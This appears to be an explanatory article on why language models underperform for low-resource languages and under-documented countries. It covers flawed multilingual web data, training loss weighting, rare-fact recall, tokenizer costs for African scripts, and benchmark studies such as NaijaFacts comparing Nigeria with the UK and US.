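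Averages over all sentences hid these problems, and developers who tested their data mainly on big languages would not have noticed them. About 93% of the sentences in mC4 were correct, because nearly two-thirds of all its sentences are in eight big languages with almost perfect text. The figure falls to 72% when every language counts equally.

The audit's figures are rough because the samples were small and some volunteers did not know the languages they were checking. But a later study, *MameLoshnLM* (2026), found similar faults in mC4's Yiddish text, where 21.9% of the documents were really in Hebrew and at least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations.

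Machine translations are harder to filter out than text in the wrong language, because a language identifier will correctly accept them. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) looked for them by finding sentences that appear on the web in several languages, and matched 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most data existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. Sentences that existed in eight or more languages were also worse translations than those that existed in only two, which suggests that machines translated them.

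The researchers examined a sample of the sentences that existed in the most languages and found that the vast majority came from shallow English articles, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They suspect that website owners translated such articles in bulk to earn advertising money. A model may therefore learn a small language partly from bad translations of these articles.

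The evidence for small languages is indirect, however. Thompson and colleagues rated translations only between English, French, German, Japanese and Chinese, and they could not calculate what share of all text in the 36 smallest languages was translated. The pages they studied date from 2017 to 2020, and translation programs have since improved, which should make newer translations more fluent but harder to detect. Languages that the programs do not support may have escaped the problem, though they tend to have very little text.

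### Wikipedia in small languages

Bad translations on Wikipedia may do more damage than those elsewhere, because developers treat Wikipedia as good text and, as Thompson and colleagues note, typically repeat its articles several times in the training data. But MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he began by deleting almost everything in it, because he thought the edition could not survive otherwise. Volunteers on the editions in four African languages told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

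Better translation programs have not ended the problem. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report by the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia editors restricted some contributors paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the AI had introduced errors.

This could become a cycle in which models learn from bad translations and people then use those models to write more articles. But the volunteers' figures are estimates, and they don't measure how much the articles harm models. To find out, researchers would have to compare a model trained with the articles to one trained without them.

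### Why developers filter anyway

Unfiltered web text is poor training material. Gururangan and colleagues describe much of it as repeated standard text, computer code, pornography and hate speech. Weak filtering can have serious consequences. Hong and colleagues recount how a researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of captioned pictures. Its makers had filtered the collection with CLIP and used a classifier to tag sexual content, but the classifier missed some of these images. The makers withdrew the collection in December 2023.

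The blocklist for C4 seems to have removed some offensive text, as Google intended. In a study by Deas and colleagues, native speakers judged a larger share of the African American Language pages to be inappropriate or stereotyping without the blocklist. They often disagreed about which pages these were, so this is weak evidence. Dodge and colleagues still advise against using blocklists to filter web text, because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and why.

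When filtering data, the trade-off between quantity and quality is harder for small languages. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their audit with a translation model's results for 21 languages. The model's scores correlated with the amount of data in a language (0.66) and with the share of it that was correct (0.44). They correlated most strongly (0.73) with the product of the two, which estimates the number of correct sentences. With only 21 languages these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that removing incorrect sentences helps less if many correct ones are removed too.

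When Kreutzer and colleagues cleaned one dataset with a better language identifier, the share of correct text rose from 8% to 80% for Lingala, a language of Central Africa, and from 2% to 33% for Oromo. But the cleaning also cut each collection from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 or fewer and removed about half of the correct ones. A developer who discards half of the good English text on the web still has plenty, but 3,000 sentences of Lingala are probably too few to build anything useful. Discarding too much text can hurt English models as well, according to earlier research that Lucy and colleagues cite.

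Finding out that a collection is bad takes much less work than repairing it. Kreutzer and colleagues found that even someone who did not speak the language could often spot serious problems by reading 100 sentences.

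## How scarce data becomes higher error

A model trained on 3,000 sentences of Lingala and billions of English ones will make more mistakes in Lingala, partly because 3,000 sentences leave out most of the language. Training also lowers the average error, and a language with few examples contributes little to that average. The way a system chooses its answers and splits text into pieces can put that language at a further disadvantage.

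### Why a small group barely moves the average

During training, a program measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Researchers call this measure the *loss*. A language model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The program adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the training examples. When these come from several groups, the average is

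average loss = sum over all groups of (group's share of the examples × loss on that group)

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) writes the loss over a whole population in the same way, weighting each group's loss by its share of the population.

Suppose one group supplies 95% of the examples and another 5%. If the error on the small group doubled from 12% to 24%, the average would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. If an adjustment to the model cut the large group's error by 1 point but raised the small group's by 10, the average would still fall by 0.45 points, so training would favour the adjustment. This would remain true until the increase in the small group's error reached 19 points.

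Such trade-offs arise only where different groups need the same part of the model to do different things. For example, "pole" means a long stick in English and is an expression of sympathy in Kiswahili. A very small model may learn only the English meaning, because that lowers its average error most. A larger model can learn both, because the surrounding words show which language the text is in.

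### How error falls as examples accumulate

Even without any trade-off, the small group has fewer examples to learn from. Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for the error on a group *g*:

error on *g* ≈ σ² / *n<sub>g</sub>*<sup>*p*</sup> + τ² / *n*<sup>*q*</sup> + δ

Here *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of examples from the group and *n* is the total number from all groups. The first term is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the second is the error that examples from any group can reduce. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. Researchers estimate σ, τ, *p*, *q* and δ by training on datasets of different sizes and mixtures.

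An invented example shows the effect of the first term. Suppose examples from other groups don't help at all, and the error on each group is 0.05 + 2*n*<sup>−0.3</sup>, where *n* now counts only that group's examples. The large group has 950,000 examples and an error of about 8.2%, while the small group has 50,000 examples and an error of about 12.8%. The average is 8.4%, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the small group's higher error.

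Error falls more slowly as data accumulate. In this example, halving the part of the error above 5% takes about ten times as many examples. New examples therefore help the small group far more: another 50,000 would lower its error by 1.5 points, but the large group's by only 0.05 points.

A dataset that copies the population's proportions therefore often doesn't give the lowest average error. Rolf and colleagues prove that if groups differ only in size, average error is lowest when small groups make up more of the data than of the population. In the invented example, with a million data points in total, the small group's share that minimizes average error is 9.4% instead of 5%. This change would cut the small group's error from 12.8% to 11.4% and raise the large group's by less than 0.1 points. The average would hardly change, so a developer watching it would have little reason to look for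 this better mixture.

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five real datasets, and the results varied a good deal. In a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, examples of one group barely helped with the other. In a set of book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from the same genre. Among photographs of skin lesions, pictures of older patients helped with younger ones, but pictures of younger patients hardly helped with older ones. The estimates were also quite uncertain, so the formula describes the general pattern better than it predicts how many Lingala sentences a developer needs.

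Giving a small group's examples extra weight in training is cheaper than collecting new ones. In these experiments, the extra weight helped most when a group had very little data, but less than a better-balanced dataset would have. It made the results worse on the book reviews.

More data for a group does not always help it. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that changing a group's share of the data is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others, depending on how distinctly the model represents the groups internally. Its broader impact statement warns that people could misuse this finding to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

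### Rare facts

A language's common grammar appears in almost every sentence of a model's training data, but many facts appear on only a few pages. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of English trivia questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of that time, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

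People who had background text to read did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. The counts of relevant documents are rough, since only about 60% of the documents in a sample they checked by hand contained relevant information.

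Adding another big English dataset may not help much, because such datasets tend to cover the same things. Kandpal and colleagues compared five of them and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others. They also estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to do well on rare facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the leading models now store rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but have more trouble recalling the rare ones. A model may therefore have learned which ministry issues land titles in Malawi and still give the wrong answer when a user asks. In that case, training on more pages about Malawi might help less than improving recall.

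How often a topic appears in the training data still matters, especially for smaller models. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock et al., 2026) tested how well 38 models recalled more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and the amount of training data on the topic. Together, these explained 60% of the variation in recall among 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within a single family. If recall of facts about countries follows the same curve, small, cheap models would fail their users first on facts about rarely covered countries.

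There is also a theoretical reason to expect errors about rare facts. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers a model whose probabilities are accurate, meaning that things it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Even if the training data contain no errors, after pretraining such a model will invent facts of this kind at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the data. If 30% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model will get roughly 30% of birthdays wrong.

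The result suggests that models will invent more answers about places few people write about, because more of the facts about those places are likely to appear only once in the training data. It doesn't mean a finished chatbot must invent answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a similar lower limit that excludes "I don't know" answers, and post-training can teach a model to give that answer more often.

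### What one language gains from another

Much of what a model learns from English text about arithmetic, medicine or the structure of a story is also useful in Kiswahili. Researchers call this *transfer*. It corresponds to the second term in Rolf and colleagues' formula, since examples from other groups also lower the error.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured transfer between 38 languages as part of 774 training experiments. They trained models on equal amounts of two languages and compared them with models trained on one. If the two-language model needed exactly twice as much training to reach the same loss, the second language had neither helped nor hurt, and the pair scored 0. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest.

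English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French was for 16. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also helped each other. Sharing a script made a large difference. Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are below zero, so most pairs interfered with each other to some extent.

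Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Urdu and Hindi are very similar when spoken, and Hindi has more text online, but people write Urdu in Arabic script and Hindi in Devanagari. The difference in script may be part of the reason Urdu did badly, although the experiment did not test this.

A large amount of English in training data is not harmful in itself. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of text in 29 other languages fixed and added English until it made up 60% of the total. The loss in the other languages hardly changed. When they instead kept the total fixed, so that English replaced text in the other languages, the loss in those languages began to rise once English passed about 40%. For a Bengali speaker, the amount of Bengali in the data therefore matters more than its ratio to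 English.

### The curse of multilinguality

A model of a given size has limited capacity, which its languages share. If a developer keeps adding languages, the model's results in each may get worse. Researchers call this the *curse of multilinguality* and disagree about how serious it is.

Longpre and colleagues describe it with a formula for the loss in one language, when a model with *N* parameters learns *K* languages and sees an amount *D* of text in each:

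loss = *L* + *A* · *K*<sup>φ</sup> / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* · *K*<sup>ψ</sup> / *D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The exponent φ measures how much extra model capacity is needed as languages are added, and ψ measures how adding them affects the amount of text needed in each. Longpre and colleagues estimated φ at 0.11, so adding languages takes up capacity, and ψ at −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text because the model also learns from the others. To cover four times as many languages without losing performance in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, but training takes about 3.8 times as much computing power.

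Foroutan and colleagues found no significant curse of multilinguality. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on between 25 and 400 languages, with English always at 40% of the text, and the loss in English was 2.678 with 25 languages and with 400. The main difference between the studies is probably how much text the added languages got. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, while Foroutan and colleagues kept the natural shares in this test, so the hundreds of small languages they added made up very little of the training data. Adding them took little away from the big languages, but it probably didn't improve the models much in the small ones either.

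Adding languages to a small model can severely reduce its performance. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examined a model that rewrites informal spelling in standard form. On average, the model did best with two or three languages. With 12, its performance had fallen by about 40%, and more data did not fix this.

In principle, adding languages could harm a model's performance much less than it does now. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs to represent languages well grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. Real models in the same study still showed the curse of multilinguality, so current training methods seem to use the models' space inefficiently.

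One way to add space is to build a model from many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. This makes the model larger without making it much slower. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 such models and ordinary ones. Going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss in the original 12 by 0.080 in ordinary models but by 0.014 in models with 32 experts, which is 83% less.

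Averages again hid losses in individual languages in another comparison, in which Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200. Restoring the model's average performance on the original 50 through more training took 1.92 times the computing power, and it still performed worse than before in 32 of them. Getting a model that was at least as good as before in all 50 took 2.32 times the computing power. These models were small by commercial standards, and the leading developers do not publish comparable figures for theirs.

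### Showing the model small languages more often

Developers can give a language with little text more influence by showing the model that text more often. The usual method is *temperature sampling*, which makes each language's share of the training proportional to *n*<sup>1/*T*</sup>, where *n* is the amount of text in the language and *T* is the temperature. When *T* is 1, each language's share of the training matches its share of the available text. As *T* rises, the shares become more equal.

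At *T* = 2, each group's share of the draws is proportional to the square root of its share of the data, so a 95/5 split becomes about 81/19. If the developer draws a million examples from the 950,000 and 50,000 in the earlier example, about 187,000 come from the small group, and the model trains on each of that group's examples nearly four times. The other 813,000 or so come from the large group, which is too few to include all 950,000 of its examples. At *T* = 3.3, the value that Foroutan and colleagues used, the split is 71/29 and the model trains on each of the small group's examples almost six times.

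Each time a text is repeated, the model learns less from it. In the earlier example, *T* = 2 would lower the small group's error from 12.8% to 10.2% only if rereading a text taught the model as much as reading a new one. After enough repetitions, the model starts to memorise the texts and gets worse on new ones, which is called overfitting.

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,000 training runs to find how many times developers can repeat scarce data before more repetition makes a model worse. Earlier research had found that developers training on a single dataset could repeat it about four times with little loss. When Sedova and colleagues mixed a scarce language with plenty of English, the best number of repetitions rose to between 15 and 20. Most of these runs used German text that they had limited artificially,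 but French and Swahili gave similar results. The best number was lower for larger models, and their largest had only 805 million parameters, so commercial models may tolerate less repetition.

These results support temperature sampling for languages with a modest amount of good text. They are also relevant to how strictly developers should filter. In a test on English text, Sedova and colleagues compared training repeatedly on the top 1% of pages, as rated by a quality filter, with training on the top 10%. By the end of training, the larger set gave clearly better results, with a loss of 2.33 against 2.80.

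But temperature sampling also repeats errors in the data, which for many small languages include the mislabelled pages and bad machine translations described in the previous section. When Foroutan and colleagues went from 25 languages to 400 with temperature sampling, the average loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. It stayed stable when languages kept their natural shares of the data. The researchers attribute the rise partly to noisy text in the smallest languages. The big languages also got less training, so the experiment does not show how much of the rise came from the noise.

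### How a majority becomes everyone

Errors can also arise after a model has learned its data correctly. Suppose 70% of the sentences about farmers in the training data use "he" and 30% use "she". A well-trained model will give "he" a probability of about 70%, but if it always chooses the most likely word, it will write "he" every time. Researchers call this exaggeration of an imbalance in the data *amplification*.

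If "he" is correct in 70% of cases, a system that always chooses "he" will be right 70% of the time. A system that randomly guessed "he" in 70% of cases and "she" in 30% would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy therefore have a reason to prefer the one that amplifies the imbalance, even though all of its errors fall on women.

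Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so they needn't reach 100/0. But many favour likely words more than the probabilities alone would. A common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which turns 70/30 into 84/16. (This setting is also called temperature, but it is unrelated to how often the model sees each language in training.) An early "he" in an answer also makes another "he" more likely later.

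Minority accounts of an event may disappear in a similar way. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on obscure facts for which sources give more than one account. The three strongest models almost always recalled at least one account, but models often omitted the others. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled all the accounts in 5.48% of cases on average, and the best with more than a trillion did so in 52.38%. Extra reasoning helped some of the leading models, but it could make smaller ones omit the less prominent account. A student who asks a small model about a disputed colonial boundary might therefore get one side's version, with no sign that another exists.

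### Why scarce languages cost more to process

Before a language model reads a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words). To build a common kind of tokenizer, developers start with bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats the process. In English text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and "th" and "e" into "the". The program stops when it has a fixed number of units, often between 100,000 and 260,000.

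By the time a tokenizer has finished merging letters that often occur together, most common English words are single tokens. Words from a language that is rare in the training sample stay in pieces because their letters did not occur together often enough to merge. The effect is strongest for languages with their own script. Each letter of the Ethiopic script, used to write Amharic, takes three bytes, so a tokenizer that has merged none of those bytes needs three tokens per letter.

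*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 11 tokenizers on the same sentences translated into African languages. The table shows tokens per word as a multiple of the English figure for the tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma 4. N'Ko is a script for the Manding languages of West Africa.

| Language | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
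| Yoruba | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

Every African language in the comparison needed more tokens per word than English in every tokenizer. Swahili has a ratio of 1.54 in GPT-5's tokenizer.

These ratios probably overstate how many more tokens the same message needs in some languages. Amharic and Zulu can put into one word what takes several in English, so a translation may have fewer words than the original. If an Amharic translation had 70 words for every 100 in English, it would need about 5 times as many tokens as the English, not 7.4. Somide acknowledges that measuring tokens per word inflates the figures for such languages. Comparing tokenizers on the same Amharic text avoids this problem, and GPT-5's tokenizer splits the text into almost three times as many tokens as Gemma 4's.

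Companies that sell access to models usually charge developers by the token. Somide estimates that a service handling a million requests a month with GPT-5 would pay about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic, assuming both languages need the same number of words. A company building an Amharic health line would pay the higher price, but the difference would not affect someone with a flat-rate chatbot subscription. Developers also have to pay in dollars. According to Somide, the price of a dollar rose from about 900 to 1,360 naira between January 2024 and June 2026, which made the same service about 51% more expensive for a Nigerian company.

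Answers also take longer, because a model writes one token at a time. An answer with seven times as many tokens takes about seven times as long at the same speed. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. With GPT-5's tokenizer, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English but only about 14,000 words of Amharic. An adviser might therefore find that the chatbot can take in a long farming manual in English but not in Amharic.

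Splitting words into more tokens may also reduce the amount of training text for languages that already have little. If a developer sets aside a billion training tokens for each language, that would cover about 820 million English words but only about 110 million Amharic words with GPT-5's tokenizer.

Developers can lower these ratios by including more of a script when they build the tokenizer. Llama 4's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than Llama 3.1's, and Meta trained the model on far more multilingual text. The ratio for Amharic fell from 9.67 in Llama 3.1 to 3.05 in Llama 4. A larger vocabulary alone is not enough, because N'Ko has a lower ratio in Qwen 3's tokenizer (5.96) than in Gemma 4's, even though Gemma 4's vocabulary is 72% larger. Users can't make these changes, because a model works only with the tokenizer it was trained with.

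A model is not necessarily less accurate in languages that cost more to process. Across 15 African languages, Somide found no significant correlation between these ratios and the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Wolof, which uses Latin letters, had a low ratio of 1.52, but the model did worse in it than in Amharic. Somide attributes this to the model having been trained on very little Wolof. If so, a better tokenizer would make its answers in Wolof cheaper but no more accurate.

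## Wrong answers: not understanding the language and not knowing the country

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, does almost as well on exam questions in Yoruba as in English. But *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight other models for official figures about Nigeria, and none got more than 31% right in any language.

These results measure different things. The *language effect* is the accuracy a model loses when people ask the same question in another language. The *knowledge effect* is the accuracy it loses when people ask the same question about another country without changing the language. Someone in Ibadan who asks about Nigeria in Yoruba may suffer from both.

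### Exam questions in other languages

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives each Claude model's score in 14 languages as a percentage of its English score. The questions come from *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), which extends MMLU, a large English multiple-choice exam, to 42 languages. The table's last column gives scores for an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, taken from an earlier version of the page.

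| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 (older test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
| Bengali | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| Swahili | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 78.3 |
| Yoruba | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 | 52.7 |

The low scores are worse than they look, because each question has four possible answers and a model that understood no Yoruba could still get 25% right by guessing. If it scored 90% in English, its score in this table would be about 28. After allowing for guessing, Haiku 4.5 lost roughly two-thirds of what it could gain by understanding the questions, and Haiku 5.5 lost less than a fifth.

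Part of that improvement may come from a change of test. The older figures in Anthropic's *Multilingual support* come from a version of MMLU translated by professionals, and the newer ones from Global-MMLU with the models set to their highest effort. But the loss was large even for the best of the older models, with Claude Opus 4.1 keeping 80.3% of its English score in Yoruba. The small, cheap models are still the weakest in Yoruba, so a company that picks one to save money makes its service worse mainly for speakers of the least supported languages.

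Older models from other companies show similar losses. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives results on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, averaged 79.5 and 52.6.

GPT-4.1's scores fell much further outside English on some tasks than on others. Its score for recognising what a user wanted fell only from 87.8 in English to 84.4, while its mathematics score fell from 82.4 to 59.9. The model may need only a few familiar words to recognise that someone wants to transfer money, but misreading one word in a mathematics problem can lead it to the wrong answer.

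A low score on AfroBench-Lite doesn't always mean that a model failed to understand the language. Llama 4 got 11.2% on the exam questions in English, well below what guessing would give, so it probably didn't answer in the format the scoring program required. The newer Claude scores suggest that leading models have since closed much of the gap, at least on exam questions.

Yoruba is also far from the worst-supported language. Hundreds of African languages have less text, and Anthropic's table covers none of them. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday common sense with questions written by hand by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. One part has the same questions in 131 language varieties. The best models did well on average, but accuracy differed by up to 68% between languages.

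### What a translated exam leaves out

A question about American law is still about American law when it is translated into Yoruba, so a model can answer it without having learned anything about Nigeria. The high scores in the table therefore show that the models can read Yoruba and use what they learned from text in other languages.

A translated exam can also overstate how well a model handles the language itself. Human and machine translations tend to keep the original sentence structure, which may make questions easier for a model trained mostly on English. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in Icelandic, warns that translated questions may reward English-oriented reasoning. It adds that published tests often end up in training data, which inflates scores. If a model has seen the English original and its answer, a translation may test little more than whether the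 model recognises the question.

*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined how well a translated exam predicts results on questions that local people wrote. It compared 29 models' scores on machine translations of MMLU into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian with their scores on seven sets of questions written in those languages, including university entrance exams, a citizenship test and a broadcaster's quiz.

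They first ranked the models on each test. Agreement with the translated exam was highest for a set of school or professional exams, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and lowest for questions about Swedish people and events, with 0.51. On this measure, 0.51 means that the two tests put about three of every four pairs of models in the same order. Someone who relied on the translated exam to choose between two models for a Swedish encyclopedia would therefore pick the wrong one about a quarter of the time.

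Even this agreement may exist because strong models do well on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's score on the local questions from its size and its reading ability in the language, then checked whether adding its score on the translated exam improved the prediction. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons. For the Swedish entrance and licensing exams, the translated exam explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models. For the questions about Swedish people and events, it did not significantly improve the prediction.

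Those Swedish questions were also the only ones without a list of answers to choose from, which may be part of the reason. But the general pattern makes sense, because schools in Sweden and the United States teach much the same chemistry, so a translated chemistry question is a fair substitute for a Swedish one. No American exam includes a question about who ran a Swedish political party. In a similar test for Yoruba, translated questions would probably be no better at predicting knowledge of Nigeria, since English-language exams cover Nigeria even less than American web pages do.

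Questions written locally have a drawback too. A Swedish quiz and a Nigerian quiz differ in difficulty, so a lower score on the Nigerian one does not show that the model has less information about Nigeria than about Sweden. To test that, researchers have to ask the same question about both countries.

### The same question about three countries

*NaijaFacts* tests models in five languages on questions about three countries. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, mostly about population and health statistics such as the number of children per woman, and translated them into English. The team then adapted each question to the United Kingdom and the United States and found the answers in each country's official statistics. In total, every model had to answer 1,500 questions.

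The eight models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 from the United States, Mistral Large 3 from France, and Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5 from China. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, are small models adapted to Nigerian or other African languages. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Questions about | In English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yoruba |
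|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| The UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| The US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

Scores are 30 points lower on English questions about Nigeria than on English questions about the United States. Asking the questions about Nigeria in Yoruba instead of English lowers scores by another 9 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that not knowing the country has a larger effect than not understanding the language.

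The relative effect of language and country depends on where the comparison starts. On questions about the United States, switching to Yoruba lowers scores by 24 points, because the models answer more of these questions correctly to begin with. When all the questions are in Yoruba, switching from the United States to Nigeria lowers scores by only 15 points.

Proportions describe the results better. Models asked in Yoruba are 56% as accurate as in English on questions about Nigeria and the United Kingdom, and 53% as accurate on questions about the United States. In either language, they are about 40% as accurate on Nigeria as on the United States. The two effects therefore roughly multiply. Accuracy falls from 50.2% for questions about the United States in English to 50.2 × 0.40 × 0.55, or about 11%, for questions about Nigeria in Yoruba. Measured this way, the country still matters more than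 the language, but not three times as much.

These averages combine models that behave very differently. On the British and American questions, switching from English to Nigerian languages changed the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 by between −6 and +3 points. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about 30 points, or two-thirds of their correct answers. But even the three strongest models, which got between 66% and 79% right on the United Kingdom and the United States in English, got only 28% or 29% right on Nigeria. Missing facts about Nigeria are by far the larger problem for people using the best models, while people using weaker models also face the models' poor understanding of Nigerian languages.

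Two models adapted to Nigerian languages still got few answers right. In English, N-ATLaS got 15% right and AfroLlama-V1 got 11%. N-ATLaS was trained on about 200,000 examples in each of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, yet it got 6% right in Igbo and 12% in Hausa. Both models are far smaller than the others, so these results do not show that adapting a large model would fail too.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the models had the right answers but could not express them in the user's language. They repeated the questions about Nigeria in the four Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yoruba and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell slightly for Hausa and Igbo.

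A model that fails on a question in Yoruba may still have learned the fact, so their inference that it has not goes too far. All eight models correctly gave the age range of the women in a Nigerian health survey when asked in English, but only four did when asked in Yoruba. The other four evidently had the answer, so they must have misread the question or failed to connect it to what they had learned in English. Because the questions were still in Yoruba, the experiment rules out trouble writing the answer as the main cause, but not trouble understanding the question.

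### How far the Nigerian result can be trusted

The 100 questions draw on far fewer than 100 independent sources. One report, the Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey of 2024, supplies the answers to 81 of the questions about Nigeria. If that report is missing from a model's training data, or if a program garbled its tables, the model may fail most of the test. The models correctly answered 8.6% of the questions from this report, compared with 59.8% of 11 questions about how the statistical system works, such as what an abbreviation stands for.

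The report also came out in 2025, perhaps too late for some of the models to have learned much from it. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on Nigeria's 2006 census, where they got 9.2% right. But only three questions come from that census, so this is a weak defence. The British and American answers are mostly recent too, but they come from a wider range of sources.

Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own, and nobody has yet checked its grading against human judgments. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own answers, since it gave Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 similar scores. It is more likely to have misgraded some answers in Yoruba or Igbo, which would make the language effect look larger or smaller than it is.

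Afolabi and colleagues also argue that a lack of web pages about Nigeria cannot explain the gap, because the models did equally well on the United States and the United Kingdom even though the United States has a much larger presence online. But as the previous section described, each extra page improves recall of rare facts less than the last, so both countries may be past the point where more pages help.

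Their explanation is that Nigeria's official figures are public but sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training data consist mostly of ordinary prose. Journalists and researchers may have repeated British and American figures in prose much more often than Nigerian ones. If so, the training data lack writing about Nigeria's statistics, rather than the statistics themselves.

### All 54 African countries

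To see whether Nigeria was unusual, Afolabi and colleagues wrote between 118 and 125 questions about each African country and put them to Claude Opus 5 in English. It correctly answered 96% of the culture questions and 98% of the politics questions, but only 26% of the statistics questions. The culture and politics questions covered well-known facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, and a test of only such facts would make the model appear to know Africa very well.

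A health official who wants to know how many children in Chad have had their vaccinations needs the kind of fact that the model usually gets wrong. But the 26% alone does not show that models know less about Africa than about other places, because this part of the study has no matching questions about rich countries and models are bad at figures in general. In LocalBench, a test about American counties cited by Afolabi and colleagues, models answered 56.8% of descriptive questions correctly and less than 15.5% of numerical ones. The evidence that models know less about Africa comes from the comparison of Nigeria with the United Kingdom and the United States.

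Scores for single countries are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 answered 34 of the 118 questions about Chad correctly, or 28.8%, the lowest share of any country. If the questions are a random sample of all those that could have been asked, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 38%. Nigeria's 36.0% and the scores of more than a dozen other countries fall within that range, so we can't conclude from this test that Chad comes last. The difference between Chad and Morocco, which had the highest score at 58.4%, is too large to be due to chance.

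Narrowing the interval for Chad to 3 points either way would take nearly 900 questions, even if the questions are independent. If many come from the same survey, as in the Nigerian set, the true uncertainty is greater. Averaging over countries reduces it, which is why the 26% for all of Africa, based on 5,358 questions, is much more precise than any national score.

### Everyday culture

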